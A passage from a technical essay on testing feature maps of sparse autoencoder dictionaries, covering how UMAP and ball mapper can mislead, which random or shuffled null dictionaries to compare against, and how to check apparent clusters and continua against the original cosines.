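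This rule doesn't directly favour features with close decoder directions, so it largely avoids the circularity of mapping only features already in clusters. If food features are close together, that is a real finding about the dictionary. Gaps between categories are less informative because the omitted features might fill them.

Yan and colleagues argue that UMAP can separate similar features and bring dissimilar ones together, and that overlapping points hide structure. In one of their examples, two features about music albums are nearest neighbours in the original space, but UMAP distorts their closeness. Their tool therefore shows a UMAP map alongside a graph made by an algorithm called ball mapper. The graph takes three steps to build:

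1. Choose some directions as centres and collect all the directions within a certain radius of each one. Each collection is called a ball.
2. Add centres until every direction is in at least one ball.
3. Draw each ball as a node, and connect two nodes if their balls share a direction.

The tool sets its initial radius at the bend in the distribution curve of all pairwise cosine distances. By default, it then repeatedly multiplies the radius by 0.9 until no node contains more than five features.

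Ball mapper avoids flattening the directions, but its result depends heavily on the radius. For 1,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions (the width of Gemma 2 2B), with distance measured as 1 minus the cosine, a ball of radius 1 contains about half of the directions, a ball of radius 0.945 contains about five, and a ball of radius 0.9 almost always contains only its centre. Changing the radius by 10% or less could therefore turn the graph from one dense mass into a network of small groups or a set of isolated points. The tool changes the radius in steps of 10%, so the starting value affects which of these appears for random directions.

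The tool shrinks the radius until all the nodes are small, so a small node is not evidence of a family. Readers also need the final radius to check whether the features in a node have higher cosines than expected by chance.

The limit on node size might also explain a difference between the UMAP and ball mapper views. In the middle layers, UMAP showed the features for the 1,448 concepts in two large clusters, while ball mapper showed several smaller ones. Yan and colleagues consider the ball mapper view more nuanced, but shrinking the radius removes overlaps between balls, which tends to break the graph into smaller pieces. The comparison does not show which view is more accurate.

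Yan and colleagues also follow a path of overlapping balls between mathematics and computer science. Such a path is weak evidence of a continuum, because two directions in the same ball are close to its centre but not necessarily to each other. If both have a cosine of 0.5 with the centre and are otherwise unrelated, their expected cosine with each other is 0.25. After several balls, the directions at the two ends of the path may be unrelated.

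The tool also uses UMAP in one of its two layouts, which places each node at the average UMAP position of its members. The other layout uses only the connections between nodes.

### What a blank map hid

Kendiukhov used UMAP with cosine distance to map the decoder directions of SAEs trained on Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity. The SAEs had 4,608 features in 1,152 dimensions for each layer of Geneformer, and 2,048 features in 512 dimensions for each layer of scGPT. The maps were structureless clouds, which Kendiukhov attributes to the directions being nearly perpendicular to one another and spread almost uniformly over the sphere. The paper does not give n_neighbors or min_dist for these maps.

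The directions are less uniform than this explanation suggests. The table compares their mean absolute cosines with those of uniform random directions. The last column gives the number of dimensions in which random directions would have the same mean absolute cosine as the reported one.

| Model | Actual dimensions | Random mean absolute cosine | Reported mean absolute cosine | Equivalent dimensions |
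|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | 1,152 | 0.024 | 0.033–0.040 | 400–585 |
| scGPT | 512 | 0.035 | 0.038–0.049 | 265–440 |

Geneformer's values are 40% to 70% above the random level, and scGPT's are 8% to 39% above it. Each layer has millions of pairs, so sampling error cannot explain these differences.

Tight families are unlikely to be the main reason Geneformer's mean absolute cosine is 0.033 rather than 0.024. They would raise it that much only if every feature had a cosine of 0.5 with about 90 others. That would also raise the ordinary mean, in which positive and negative cosines cancel, to about 0.01, but Kendiukhov reports only 0.0007. Negative cosines must therefore offset the extra positive ones, as happens when directions use some dimensions more than others.

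The low mean does not rule out small families. If the entire dictionary consisted of families of seven with mutual cosines of 0.5 and was otherwise random, the ordinary mean would also be about 0.0007. A UMAP map would probably reveal so many families, but viewers could easily miss a few among 4,608 points. Cosines between nearest neighbours would help show whether such families exist, but the paper does not report them.

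The blank maps also did not show the modules, the large groups of features that are active together. Cosines between features in the same module were only 0.075 standard deviations higher than between features in different modules. In a layer with eight equal modules, an average of 1.75 of a feature's 14 nearest neighbours would belong to its own module by chance. If the cosines are roughly normally distributed, the reported difference raises this average to about 2.1. UMAP could hardly reconstruct the modules from such neighbour lists at any setting.

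Kendiukhov then drew the features according to which ones are active together. The layout pulls linked features toward each other, and the modules appear as separate communities. However, it includes only links within modules. Almost any division of the features would look well separated if the links between groups were removed, so the picture does not confirm the modules.

The underlying links have better support because Kendiukhov tested them against shuffled data and kept only those that passed a significance threshold of 0.001. The 4,598 live features in Geneformer's layer 11 form about 10.6 million pairs, so about 10,600 should pass by chance, but 388,103 passed. This is strong evidence that many features are active together more often than expected by chance. It does not establish that they form eight distinct modules, because the clustering algorithm can also divide a random graph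 into groups.

Kendiukhov also mapped the features by their biological annotations, using UMAP with n_neighbors of 15 and min_dist of 0.1. The map mainly separates annotated features from unannotated ones, which is unsurprising because the latter have no terms to place them by. A t-SNE map of only the annotated features, at a perplexity of 20, showed small groups that partly matched the modules. This partial match supports a link between activity and biological function, but it is not evidence about decoder directions.

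### The comparisons that researchers made

The table shows how each team made its maps and the main comparison or check that accompanied them.

| Work | Directions | Method and reported settings | Comparison or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Two or three dictionaries together, 512 dimensions | UMAP, cosine, n_neighbors 15, min_dist 0.05 or 0.01 | Families already identified from activations |
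| Templeton and colleagues | Features of Claude 3 Sonnet, dimension withheld | UMAP | Meanings of the nearest features by cosine |
| Mudide and colleagues | Switch SAE features, 768 dimensions | t-SNE | Near-copies in ordinary SAEs of the same size |
| *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters* | Only clustered features, 768 or 2,304 dimensions | HDBSCAN with a minimum size of 3, then UMAP | Meanings of selected clusters |
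| Yan and colleagues | Features that match chosen concepts, 2,304 dimensions | UMAP and ball mapper, at most five features per node | UMAP against ball mapper |
| Kendiukhov | Separate dictionaries for each layer, 1,152 or 512 dimensions | UMAP, cosine | Cosines within and between modules |

Bricken and colleagues, Team Steer, Yan and colleagues, and Kendiukhov all published their maps without a map of random directions, made with the same settings, for comparison. Templeton and colleagues' section on neighbourhoods doesn't include one either. The comparisons they did make can support particular families of features, but they cannot show how many clusters the same procedure would find in a dictionary that has no clusters.

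This control would take little compute for most of these maps. For Bricken and colleagues' first map, it would mean generating 4,608 random directions in 512 dimensions, then applying UMAP with the same settings and the same HDBSCAN step. The number and size of the resulting clusters would show how much of the published list could come from chance and the method.

The control has to repeat every step, including the selection of features. For Team Steer's maps, the control would run HDBSCAN on random directions, discard the points it labels as noise and map only the rest. A map of the complete random dictionary would probably look like an even cloud, but it would differ from the real map partly because most of the real features had been deleted.

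## Which random or shuffled dictionary is the right comparison?

The right null dictionary, random or shuffled, depends on the claim about the feature map, because each one rules out only the explanations built into it. If a real dictionary looks different from uniform random directions, it may contain families of features, or its directions may use some dimensions more than others. Comparing it with a null dictionary that has the same uneven use of dimensions can distinguish these explanations.

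The table lists null dictionaries that can be built without training another SAE. Each is built from the n real decoder directions, written as the rows of an n × d matrix, and its new rows are then scaled to length one.

| Null dictionary | Recipe | Keeps | Destroys | What a difference from it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Draw every entry from the same normal distribution | n and d | Everything else | The directions are not independent and evenly spread |
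| Matched to the decoder | Draw rows from a normal distribution with the decoder's mean and covariance | Shared component, uneven use of dimensions | Clumps, gaps and chains | There is structure beyond one uneven cloud |
| Matched to the activations | The same, with the covariance of the model's activations | Uneven use of dimensions by the activations | Anything specific to the dictionary | The directions are not just a random sample with the activations' spread |
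| Column shuffle | Shuffle each coordinate's values across the features, one coordinate at a time | The set of values in each coordinate | Links between coordinates | Values in different coordinates go together |
| Row shuffle | Shuffle the values within each feature, one feature at a time | How far each feature concentrates on a few coordinates | Which coordinates the features use | Features favour particular coordinates or combinations of them |

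### Shuffles that test nothing

Shuffling the order of the features leaves the point cloud unchanged, so any difference between the two maps comes from the random steps in UMAP or t-SNE. It is easy to do this by mistake, because NumPy's basic shuffle function reorders whole rows, while a column shuffle requires shuffling each column separately.

Rotating the whole dictionary is just as uninformative. If R is a rotation matrix, then (Ra)·(Rb) = a·b for any two directions a and b, so every number in the matrix may change while every cosine stays the same. Reordering the columns also keeps the same set of cosines. Sorting all the pairwise cosines in the real dictionary and in the null, then comparing the two lists, catches both mistakes. If the lists are identical, the null is not a useful comparison.

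Shuffling the labels on a finished map tests only whether features with related meanings lie close together. For example, three of the 4,096 features in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary A/1 are base64 features. If we assigned the labels at random, the chance that the other two would both be among the 15 nearest neighbours of the first is about 1 in 80,000, so finding them there would be strong evidence that related features do lie close together. It would not show whether the gap around them is real, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the map or its gaps. The test also fails if someone used the map to choose the labels.

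### A column shuffle on a small matrix

Four features with four coordinates each are enough to show what a column shuffle does.

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) |
| B | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) |
| D | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8, 0, 0.6) |

Before the shuffle, the features form two families. A and B have a cosine of 0.96, as do C and D, and every other pair is at a right angle. Afterwards, four of the six pairs have a cosine of 0.48 and none has a higher one, so the families are gone. Each coordinate keeps the same four values, so the column totals don't change and the average of the six cosines is still 0.32. A column shuffle therefore roughly preserves a component that all features share. The new rows have length one in this example, but they usually need rescaling.

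Column shuffles are most useful when the coordinates are meaningful, as in an SAE trained on a layer of neurons. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda found that about 4% of the features that fired reasonably often depended mainly on a single neuron, another 4% on two to ten neurons, and the rest on many. Suppose five features in our running example of 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions each have a value of 0.8 on the same neuron. That neuron alone contributes 0.64 to the cosine of each pair. The shuffle moves the five large values to five random features, whose other entries have squares adding up to about 1. After rescaling, any two of these features have a cosine of about 0.64/1.64, or 0.39, far above the 0.16 of a typical chance neighbour. The shuffled dictionary therefore also contains a group of five, so a shared neuron is enough to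 explain the real group.

The result of a column shuffle depends on the choice of axes. If two coordinates have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the points lie close to a line and their effective dimension is 1.1. A column shuffle removes the correlation and raises the effective dimension to 2, which is too high for a fair comparison. One remedy is to rotate the dictionary to its principal axes before shuffling. The coordinates are then already uncorrelated, so the shuffle roughly keeps the covariance as well as the shape of the distribution along each axis.

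### Uniform random directions

Uniform random directions are the easiest null to generate and to reject. A commenter on Nanda's replication compared them with the features that fired on more than one token in 10,000. The layer has 2,048 neurons, so cosines between random directions would have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 0.0005. The features' cosines had a mean of 0.0026 and a variance of 0.002, and the excess remained when the commenter left out features that depend on a few neurons.

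Nanda guessed that the numbers were too small to mean much. This is fair for the mean, but quadrupling the variance doubles the standard deviation, from 0.022 to 0.045. If the cosines are roughly normal, the typical nearest-neighbour cosine among these 6,500 or so features would be 0.17 instead of 0.08. As in the earlier example of unequal dimensions, this increase could happen without any families.

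### Directions with a matched covariance

The matched null is stricter because it reproduces the overall spread of the cosines. By the formula for the effective dimension, that spread depends only on how unevenly the directions are distributed across the dimensions. The real dictionary can differ from this null only in other ways, such as closer nearest neighbours or gaps between groups.

Drawing the null directions around the decoder's actual mean preserves any component that the real directions share. Null directions drawn around zero would point both ways along that component, so their pairwise cosines would average 0, although those of the real directions do not.

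The other problem is estimating the covariance from too few directions. Some dimensions then look more used than others by chance, and directions sampled from that estimate really are uneven. If a dictionary of 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions were uniform, the variance of the cosine in its matched null would be about 1/512 + 1/4,096, and the cosines would spread 6% more widely than in the dictionary itself. With only 512 directions, the excess would be about 41%. A researcher can correct this by moving the estimated variances towards their average until the null has the same mean squared cosine between different directions as the real dictionary.

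A matched null can also reproduce real structure, so that a comparison with it misses that structure. Suppose the running example consisted of two equal families, with a cosine of about 0.3 between members of the same family and about 0 between members of different ones. The difference between the families would give the covariance one dimension with a large variance. The null would spread its points along that dimension in a single bell curve, with some points far out at either end. By a rough calculation, the typical nearest-neighbour cosine would be about 0.4 in both dictionaries, so comparing nearest neighbours would not reveal the families. They would show only as two peaks along that dimension, where the null has one. The principal-axis shuffle would remove even this difference, because it would preserve the two peaks.

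A null that matches the covariance of the activations weights features differently from one that matches the covariance of the decoder directions. If features fire independently and the SAE reconstructs well, the activation covariance is roughly a sum over all features, where feature i contributes dᵢdᵢᵀ (the matrix of products of its direction's entries) multiplied by the variance of its strength. Features that fire often and strongly therefore dominate, whereas the decoder's covariance counts each direction once. A dimension that matters to a few very active features may be prominent in the activation-matched null and barely noticeable in the decoder-matched one.

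Stefan Heimersheim compared the decoder cosines of public GPT-2 Small SAEs, before blocks 1 and 10, with those of two of these nulls: random directions, and random directions with the same covariance as typical activations. Plotting both nulls together shows how much of any departure from uniformity the activations' covariance accounts for.

Even if features are closer together than under both nulls, the comparison doesn't show why. They may be finer versions of one concept, or they may be composites that share a part, since an SAE can activate fewer features by using one for two concepts that often occur together. A feature for deception in exams would then lie near other features that involve deception, even if the model represents deception and exams separately.

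### SAEs trained on random transformers

The nulls so far leave out SAE training, which can produce structure of its own. We can include it by training an SAE on the activations of a randomised transformer. This null keeps the text, the architecture and the SAE's training procedure, but destroys what the transformer learned.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (An earlier version had the bolder title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They compared five versions of each model:

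- the trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and output weights left in place
- the model as it was before training
- a control in which the trained model receives fresh random noise for every token, so that no token has a consistent vector

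For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features, based on texts that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In small models such as Pythia-70M, the randomised versions scored noticeably worse. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

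The features differed more than the scores suggest. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, whereas in the randomised models features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens in every layer. A feature that fires only on the word "file" is easy to describe correctly, so it can score well even if the model has learned nothing.

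A random transformer can preserve such features because multiplying by a random matrix W does not remove sparse structure. If an input is x = Dz, where z has only a few nonzero entries and the columns of D are their directions, then Wx = (WD)z, so the same entries are active but their directions are new. Experiments with small random networks suggested that the nonlinear steps may also make activations sparser, but Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

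For feature maps, it matters whether the random transformer keeps its trained embeddings. A large random matrix roughly preserves angles, so if the embeddings of "north" and "south" are close, features for those words may also be close after random layers. A family of features that appears in a null with trained embeddings may therefore come from the embeddings alone. Randomising the embeddings too removes the learned similarity between words, so a difference from that null could come from the embeddings or from later layers.

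### SAEs with random decoder directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* leaves the language model intact and restricts the SAE instead. Its main tests use activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions. The frozen-decoder baseline keeps the decoder directions at their random starting values and trains the rest of the SAE. The soft-frozen baseline lets each decoder direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at or above 0.8. The third baseline freezes the encoder's directions and trains the decoder.

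The table gives results, averaged over three seeds, for one type of SAE with about 160 active features per token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reconstructs. Probing measures how accurately the best single feature predicts a concept such as sentiment or programming language. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others.

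| SAE | Random starting directions | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Uniform | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Uniform | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | Matched to activations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder | Uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder | Uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The interpretability test had GPT-4o mini describe 200 random features per SAE and use each description to sort 100 texts by whether they activate the feature. The headline accuracy was 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. For the type of SAE in the table, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88. Both it and the frozen-encoder version had some features with descriptions such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

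The paper's conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is somewhat too strong. Its headline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing come from different baselines, and no single baseline reaches both. In tests on two models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each condition had only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons may have missed real differences.

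The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because a minimum cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a concept can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, about 29 standard deviations above chance in 2,304 dimensions. Two perpendicular directions can turn towards each other until their cosine is 0.96. A close match with an arbitrary concept is still practically impossible, because random starting directions almost never have a cosine of 0.8 or more with it, but partial matches and families of similar directions can easily form. Raising the minimum to 0.95 still lets a perpendicular direction reach a cosine of 0.31 with the concept, and it lowered the probing and editing scores only to 0.637 and 0.681.

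Only the fully frozen decoder is a true null dictionary for a feature map. Its directions are the uniform or activation-matched random directions described above, but each point also has a learned firing pattern that someone can label.

### Sensible labels on random points

The frozen decoder's probing scores suggest that at least some points on a map of purely random directions could have sensible labels. The encoder still learns when to use each direction, so it can activate a direction on inputs that have something in common. Chance also raises the scores, because the test picks the best of tens of thousands of features for each concept. Convincing labels on many points of a map are therefore weak evidence that the directions mean anything.

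Labels that agree between neighbours are better evidence. Among 73,728 uniform random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the typical nearest neighbour has a cosine of only about 0.09, so there is little reason to expect a related label. Activation-matched directions have closer neighbours, which may fire on partly overlapping inputs, so some agreement is likely. People who see labels about deadlines next to labels about quantities may also find a common theme where none exists. To measure this, a researcher could map a frozen-decoder SAE, label it with the same pipeline as the real one, and ask raters to name regions on both maps without knowing which is which. The extra training is practical, since each SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours on one GPU.

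When a trained SAE and a random baseline get similar scores, the result needs a closer look. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on vectors that summarise a year of satellite images for each 10-metre pixel of land. They counted how many of 20 concept groups, such as water or cropland, each feature could help identify. On AlphaEarth, a set of 64-dimensional vectors, 88% of the trained SAE's features matched at most one group, compared with 89% for an SAE with a frozen random decoder.

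Both figures are high mainly because of sparsity. In the trained SAE, 80% of the features matched no group. To match one, a feature typically had to fire on at least 30% of the group's pixels (or of the other pixels), but the average feature fired on only 1.6% of all pixels. More features matched some group with the frozen decoder (234) than in the trained SAE (136). Training did improve reconstruction. With 16 active features per pixel, the trained SAEs left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, while the frozen-decoder version left 22%. On a second dataset, the figures were 8.4% and 47%.

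Benson and colleagues conclude that specific features follow from sparsity, but accurate reconstruction requires a learned dictionary. Learned directions therefore fit the data better than random ones, but this does not show whether they form families. A map of the AlphaEarth dictionary would also need its own baseline. Among 1,024 random directions in 64 dimensions, the typical nearest neighbour has a cosine of about 0.39, far higher than chance would produce in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

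### Are the SAEs or the scores at fault?

Defenders of SAEs attribute much of this to the scores. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers consider the results of Heap and colleagues valid but think the automatic labelling method explains part of them. The writer of the reply is also unsurprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

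In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, and the results support the defenders' view. Two of the measures should not be used at their normal settings, according to the audit, and the others are noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers assume. Even the most reliable one, a form of probing, could barely separate variants of the same type of SAE. A random baseline that scores nearly as well as a trained SAE is weaker evidence against SAEs if the test also cannot distinguish two trained SAEs.

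The two critical papers largely agree. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained transformers learn, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes its findings as a critique of evaluation methods. The dispute matters less for feature maps than for SAEs in general, because a high score for a feature's label does not validate its position on a map, whichever side is right.

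### Unused features

An unused feature can stay close to its random starting direction because it gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. In a map of the trained SAE, such features are in effect points from a random dictionary. Reconstruction can also improve greatly before the directions move far. In one SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explained variance was 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, yet most decoder directions had barely changed by that early point. A map of a briefly trained SAE may therefore mostly show its starting directions.

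Unused features also distort the covariance, so they should be removed before the null is built. Suppose 65% of the directions in the running example are unused and uniformly random, while the other 35% have an effective dimension of 173. The whole dictionary then has an effective dimension of about 413. A null matched to the whole dictionary would make ordinary live features look too close to one another. The null should match the live features alone, in both covariance and number of directions.

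The threshold for calling a feature unused can change the map substantially. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* sets it at one activation per million tokens, which excludes at most 1% of features in the SAEs for which it gives rates. In Nanda's replication, none of the 16,384 features was completely dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder direction, but their decoder directions varied widely. They would form a large clump in a map of encoder directions and be scattered among the other features in a map of decoder directions. Researchers should state the threshold and the number of tokens they checked, and apply the same rule to any null that involves SAE training.

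Unused directions may no longer be random. Bricken and colleagues gave dead features new directions during training, and the dead features that Michaud and colleagues examined in Gemma Scope were near-duplicates. Comparing each direction with its saved starting value shows whether it has moved. Unused features that have not moved can serve as a small extra null, because they went through the same training run.

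### Near-duplicates

Uniform random dictionaries of this size contain no near-duplicates, so a real dictionary with a few hundred near-duplicate pairs will differ from them even if it has no larger families of similar features. One option is to keep a single feature from each set of near-duplicates, then generate a random dictionary of the reduced size for comparison. If the groups on the map remain, near-duplicates do not explain them.

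The other option is to give the null as many copies as the real dictionary. To add a partner with cosine c to a null direction r, choose a random unit vector s at a right angle to r and use

r′ = c r + √(1 − c²) s

The null then has the same number of close pairs, and a difference from it points to larger or more organised groups.

Removing copies can also remove real structure. In the first section's ring of 24 directions spaced 15 degrees apart, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97, so a rule that removes one member of every pair above 0.9 would leave only 12. Researchers should therefore show the map with and without the removal, and check whether close features fire on the same inputs or on different stretches of a continuous range.

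An SAE trained on artificial data can show how many near-duplicates training creates by itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* drew 3,200 independent random directions in 100 dimensions, summed about 20 of them to make each artificial activation, and trained SAEs on the results to test whether they would recover the directions. The same design would work as a null for feature maps. The true directions have no families and fire independently, so any family of learned directions that are closer together than chance predicts must come from SAE training.

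A second SAE trained on the same model with a different random seed is also a useful reference, but it is not a null because it keeps all the model's structure. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. A family that stands out from every null but appears with only one seed may be a product of that training run.

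## How can a group seen on the map be tested in the original space?

Testing a group takes four steps, and their order matters because a researcher who has already seen the map can easily end up choosing settings and measurements that favour it.

1. Write down every choice in advance: which features to include, the mapping method with its settings and random seeds, what counts as a group, and which measurements will decide.
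2. Generate many null dictionaries and map them with the same code as the real one, including any selection of features.
3. Remove the names from the maps, shuffle them, and ask someone who doesn't know which map is real to outline the groups on each.
4. Go back to the original vectors and measure every outlined group, real and null.

In the blind step, a judge who sees no difference between the real map and 19 null maps picks the real one 1 time in 20, so a correct pick is some evidence that the real map differs. But judges may recognise the real map by something irrelevant, such as a lopsided outline, so the groups they draw are more informative than their guess. If a judge outlines 40 groups on the real map and 10 on a typical null map, chance could account for about 10 of the 40.

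How many null dictionaries are enough depends on the question. Johnson, Kath and Mani (2022), in *EMBEDR*, a method for checking maps of single-cell data, usually made 25 maps of the real data and 10 of null data, but found that three and one were enough to see the broad pattern. A p-value needs more. If b out of B null dictionaries score at least as high as the real one, then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

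With 19 nulls p cannot fall below 0.05, and with 999 it cannot fall below 0.001.

### Four measurements

The first measurement checks the map itself. Let N(i) be the k features with the highest cosine to feature i, and M(i) the k features closest to it on the map. The share of neighbours that the map keeps is

K(i) = |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

averaged over all features. Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, used k = 10 and got an average of 0.77 for a tuned t-SNE map of cells from the polyp Hydra. Placing 4,096 points at random would give about 0.002. Herring and Lister (2025), in *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention*, object to using this share as a measure of preserved structure. On a feature map, as noted earlier, the neighbours it keeps may be chance ones.

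The second measurement therefore looks at how close the neighbours are. For each feature, take its highest cosine with any other feature,

s(i) = max cᵢⱼ over all j ≠ i

and compare the whole distribution of these values with the null's. One convenient summary is the number of real features above a level that only 1% of null features exceed. In the running example of 4,096 uniform random directions in 512 dimensions, that level is about 0.20. If 300 real features exceed it, chance accounts for about 41 of them.

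Separation is a property of a particular group G. For each member i, let aᵢ be its mean cosine with the other members and bᵢ its highest cosine with any feature outside the group. The gap is the average difference:

gap(G) = mean of (aᵢ − bᵢ) over the members of G

A positive gap means members are typically closer to their own group than to the nearest outsider. The silhouette score from earlier can also be computed on the original vectors, but it compares a group with the average member of another cluster. Most features in a dictionary may belong to no cluster, and a few outsiders very close to the group barely change that average. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* shows that neither number can be recovered from the map.

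Finally, repeating the map with different seeds and settings tests whether the group is stable. The measure is the share of pairs in G whose points are each among the other's 15 nearest on the map, averaged over the runs. A low average suggests that the group is an accident of one layout, but a high average does not rule out that the points are close by chance.

The three readings of a map need different combinations of these checks. A claim that only says two adjacent features are related can be tested by checking whether each is high on the other's list of cosines and whether their cosine is unusual among those of nearest neighbours in the null. A claim about neighbours in general needs K and the distribution of s. A claim about a cluster also needs a positive gap that is larger than the gaps of groups found in the same way on null maps, and a claim about a continuum needs further tests.

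### Testing a continuum

Suppose some features form a band on the map, and their themes seem to change from one end to the other. Neighbours along the band should have cosines above the null's nearest-neighbour level, but that isn't enough, because chance links also form chains. A chance chain and an arc differ in the cosines between directions a few steps apart. If each direction has a cosine of c with the one before it and is otherwise random, directions k steps apart have an expected cosine of cᵏ. On an arc with equal steps of angle θ, the cosine is cos(kθ).

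For a chance chain with c = 0.15, the expected cosines after one, two and three steps are 0.15, 0.02 and 0.003, so the ends are nearly orthogonal. For the ring of 24 directions described earlier, with steps of 15 degrees, the cosines are 0.97, 0.87 and 0.71. Plotting cosine against the number of steps is probably the most useful single check on a band.

The next check is whether the original space gives the same order as the map. Put the map away, link each feature in the band to its few closest companions by cosine, and find the two features with the longest shortest path between them. Order the rest by their path length from one of these ends. Spearman's rank correlation then compares this order with the order on the map:

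ρ = 1 − 6 Σ δᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of features and δᵢ is the difference between feature i's two positions. A value of −1 is as good as 1 because a band can be read from either end. With five features, 2 of the 120 possible orders match perfectly, forward or backward, so a random order has a 1 in 60 chance of a perfect match. With eight features, the chance is 1 in 20,160.

Those odds are too generous because they assume that the two orders are unrelated. UMAP draws the band from much the same links, so a chance chain may also get a high ρ. The fair comparison is with bands that someone picked out on null maps. To test the themes, people who have seen neither the map nor the cosines should sort the features by what each feature responds to, say from cold to hot. A second rank correlation, between their order and the order from the cosines, tests whether meaning changes along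 with angle.

A map can show separate clusters as a continuum or split a continuum into separate clusters. On the published t-SNE map of Hydra, the male germline cells formed a continuum, but Xia and colleagues concluded from gene activity that they belonged to two clusters. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2024) gives an example of the opposite error, a map that splits a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled into a spiral) in two. To test a break in a band of features, one can compare the cosines between decoder directions across the break with those between neighbours elsewhere in the band. If they are about the same, the break is an artifact of the map.

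### Two groups of five features

In a dictionary of 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, five features might touch on the map. In one possible case, four of the ten pairs among them have a cosine of about 0.15 and form a chain, while the other six pairs have cosines close to 0.

This group could easily arise by chance. In a uniform random dictionary, a feature has an average of 1.34 neighbors with a cosine of at least 0.15, and about 74% of features have at least one. The expected number of five-feature chains in which every consecutive pair has a cosine of at least 0.15 is 4,096 × 1.34⁴ / 2, or about 6,600. The gap is also negative, because the members' average cosine with each other is 0.06, while each typically has a cosine of 0.16 with a feature outside the group.

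Only four of the ten cosines are near 0.15. If all ten were, uniform chance could not plausibly explain the group, because we would expect to find one like it in far fewer than one in a billion random dictionaries. A cosine of 0.15 is ordinary between a direction and its nearest neighbour, but not for all ten pairs in a group. Anyone who tests a group should therefore list all its cosines instead of quoting a typical one.

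In the second case, all ten cosines are near 0.5. In a whole dictionary of uniformly random directions, the expected number of pairs that close is below 10⁻²⁶, so uniform chance can't explain the group. If the rest of the dictionary looks random, each member's cosine with its nearest direction outside the group is about 0.16, so the gap is 0.34.

A null matched to the decoder's covariance could still change the verdict. Suppose one axis holds 10% of the variance in this null before we scale the rows to length one, and the other 511 axes share the rest equally. A direction more than three standard deviations out along that axis has at least half its squared length there, so its cosine with the axis is about 0.71 or more. Two such directions at the same end have an expected cosine of at least 0.5 (0.71 × 0.71). Among 4,096 draws from a normal distribution, about 5.5 lie that far out at each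 end.

So this null would typically contain a group of about five features with cosines around 0.5 at each end of the axis, even though it has no families. Five such features could not have created the axis by themselves, because they contribute only about 3 of the dictionary's 4,096 units of squared length and the axis needs about 410.

| Group of five | Mean cosine inside | Nearest outsider | Gap | Silhouette against the rest |
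|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of chance neighbours | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Family in an otherwise random dictionary | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Far end of a dominant axis | about 0.54 | about 0.53 | about 0 | about 0.32 |

The last two groups have similar cosines and silhouette scores, but only the family has a gap between its members and other features. The five features outlined at the end of the axis are the extreme part of a gradual tail, since about 50 features at each end have a cosine of 0.6 or more with the axis. If no outsider has a cosine above 0.16 with the five real features, the matched null explains their closeness to one another but not their isolation, and the case for a family still holds. It fails if the closest outsiders have cosines of about 0.5.

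### Choosing a group by eye

People choose a group because its points are close together, so a standard test of whether they are close together will nearly always give a positive result if it doesn't account for how the group was chosen.

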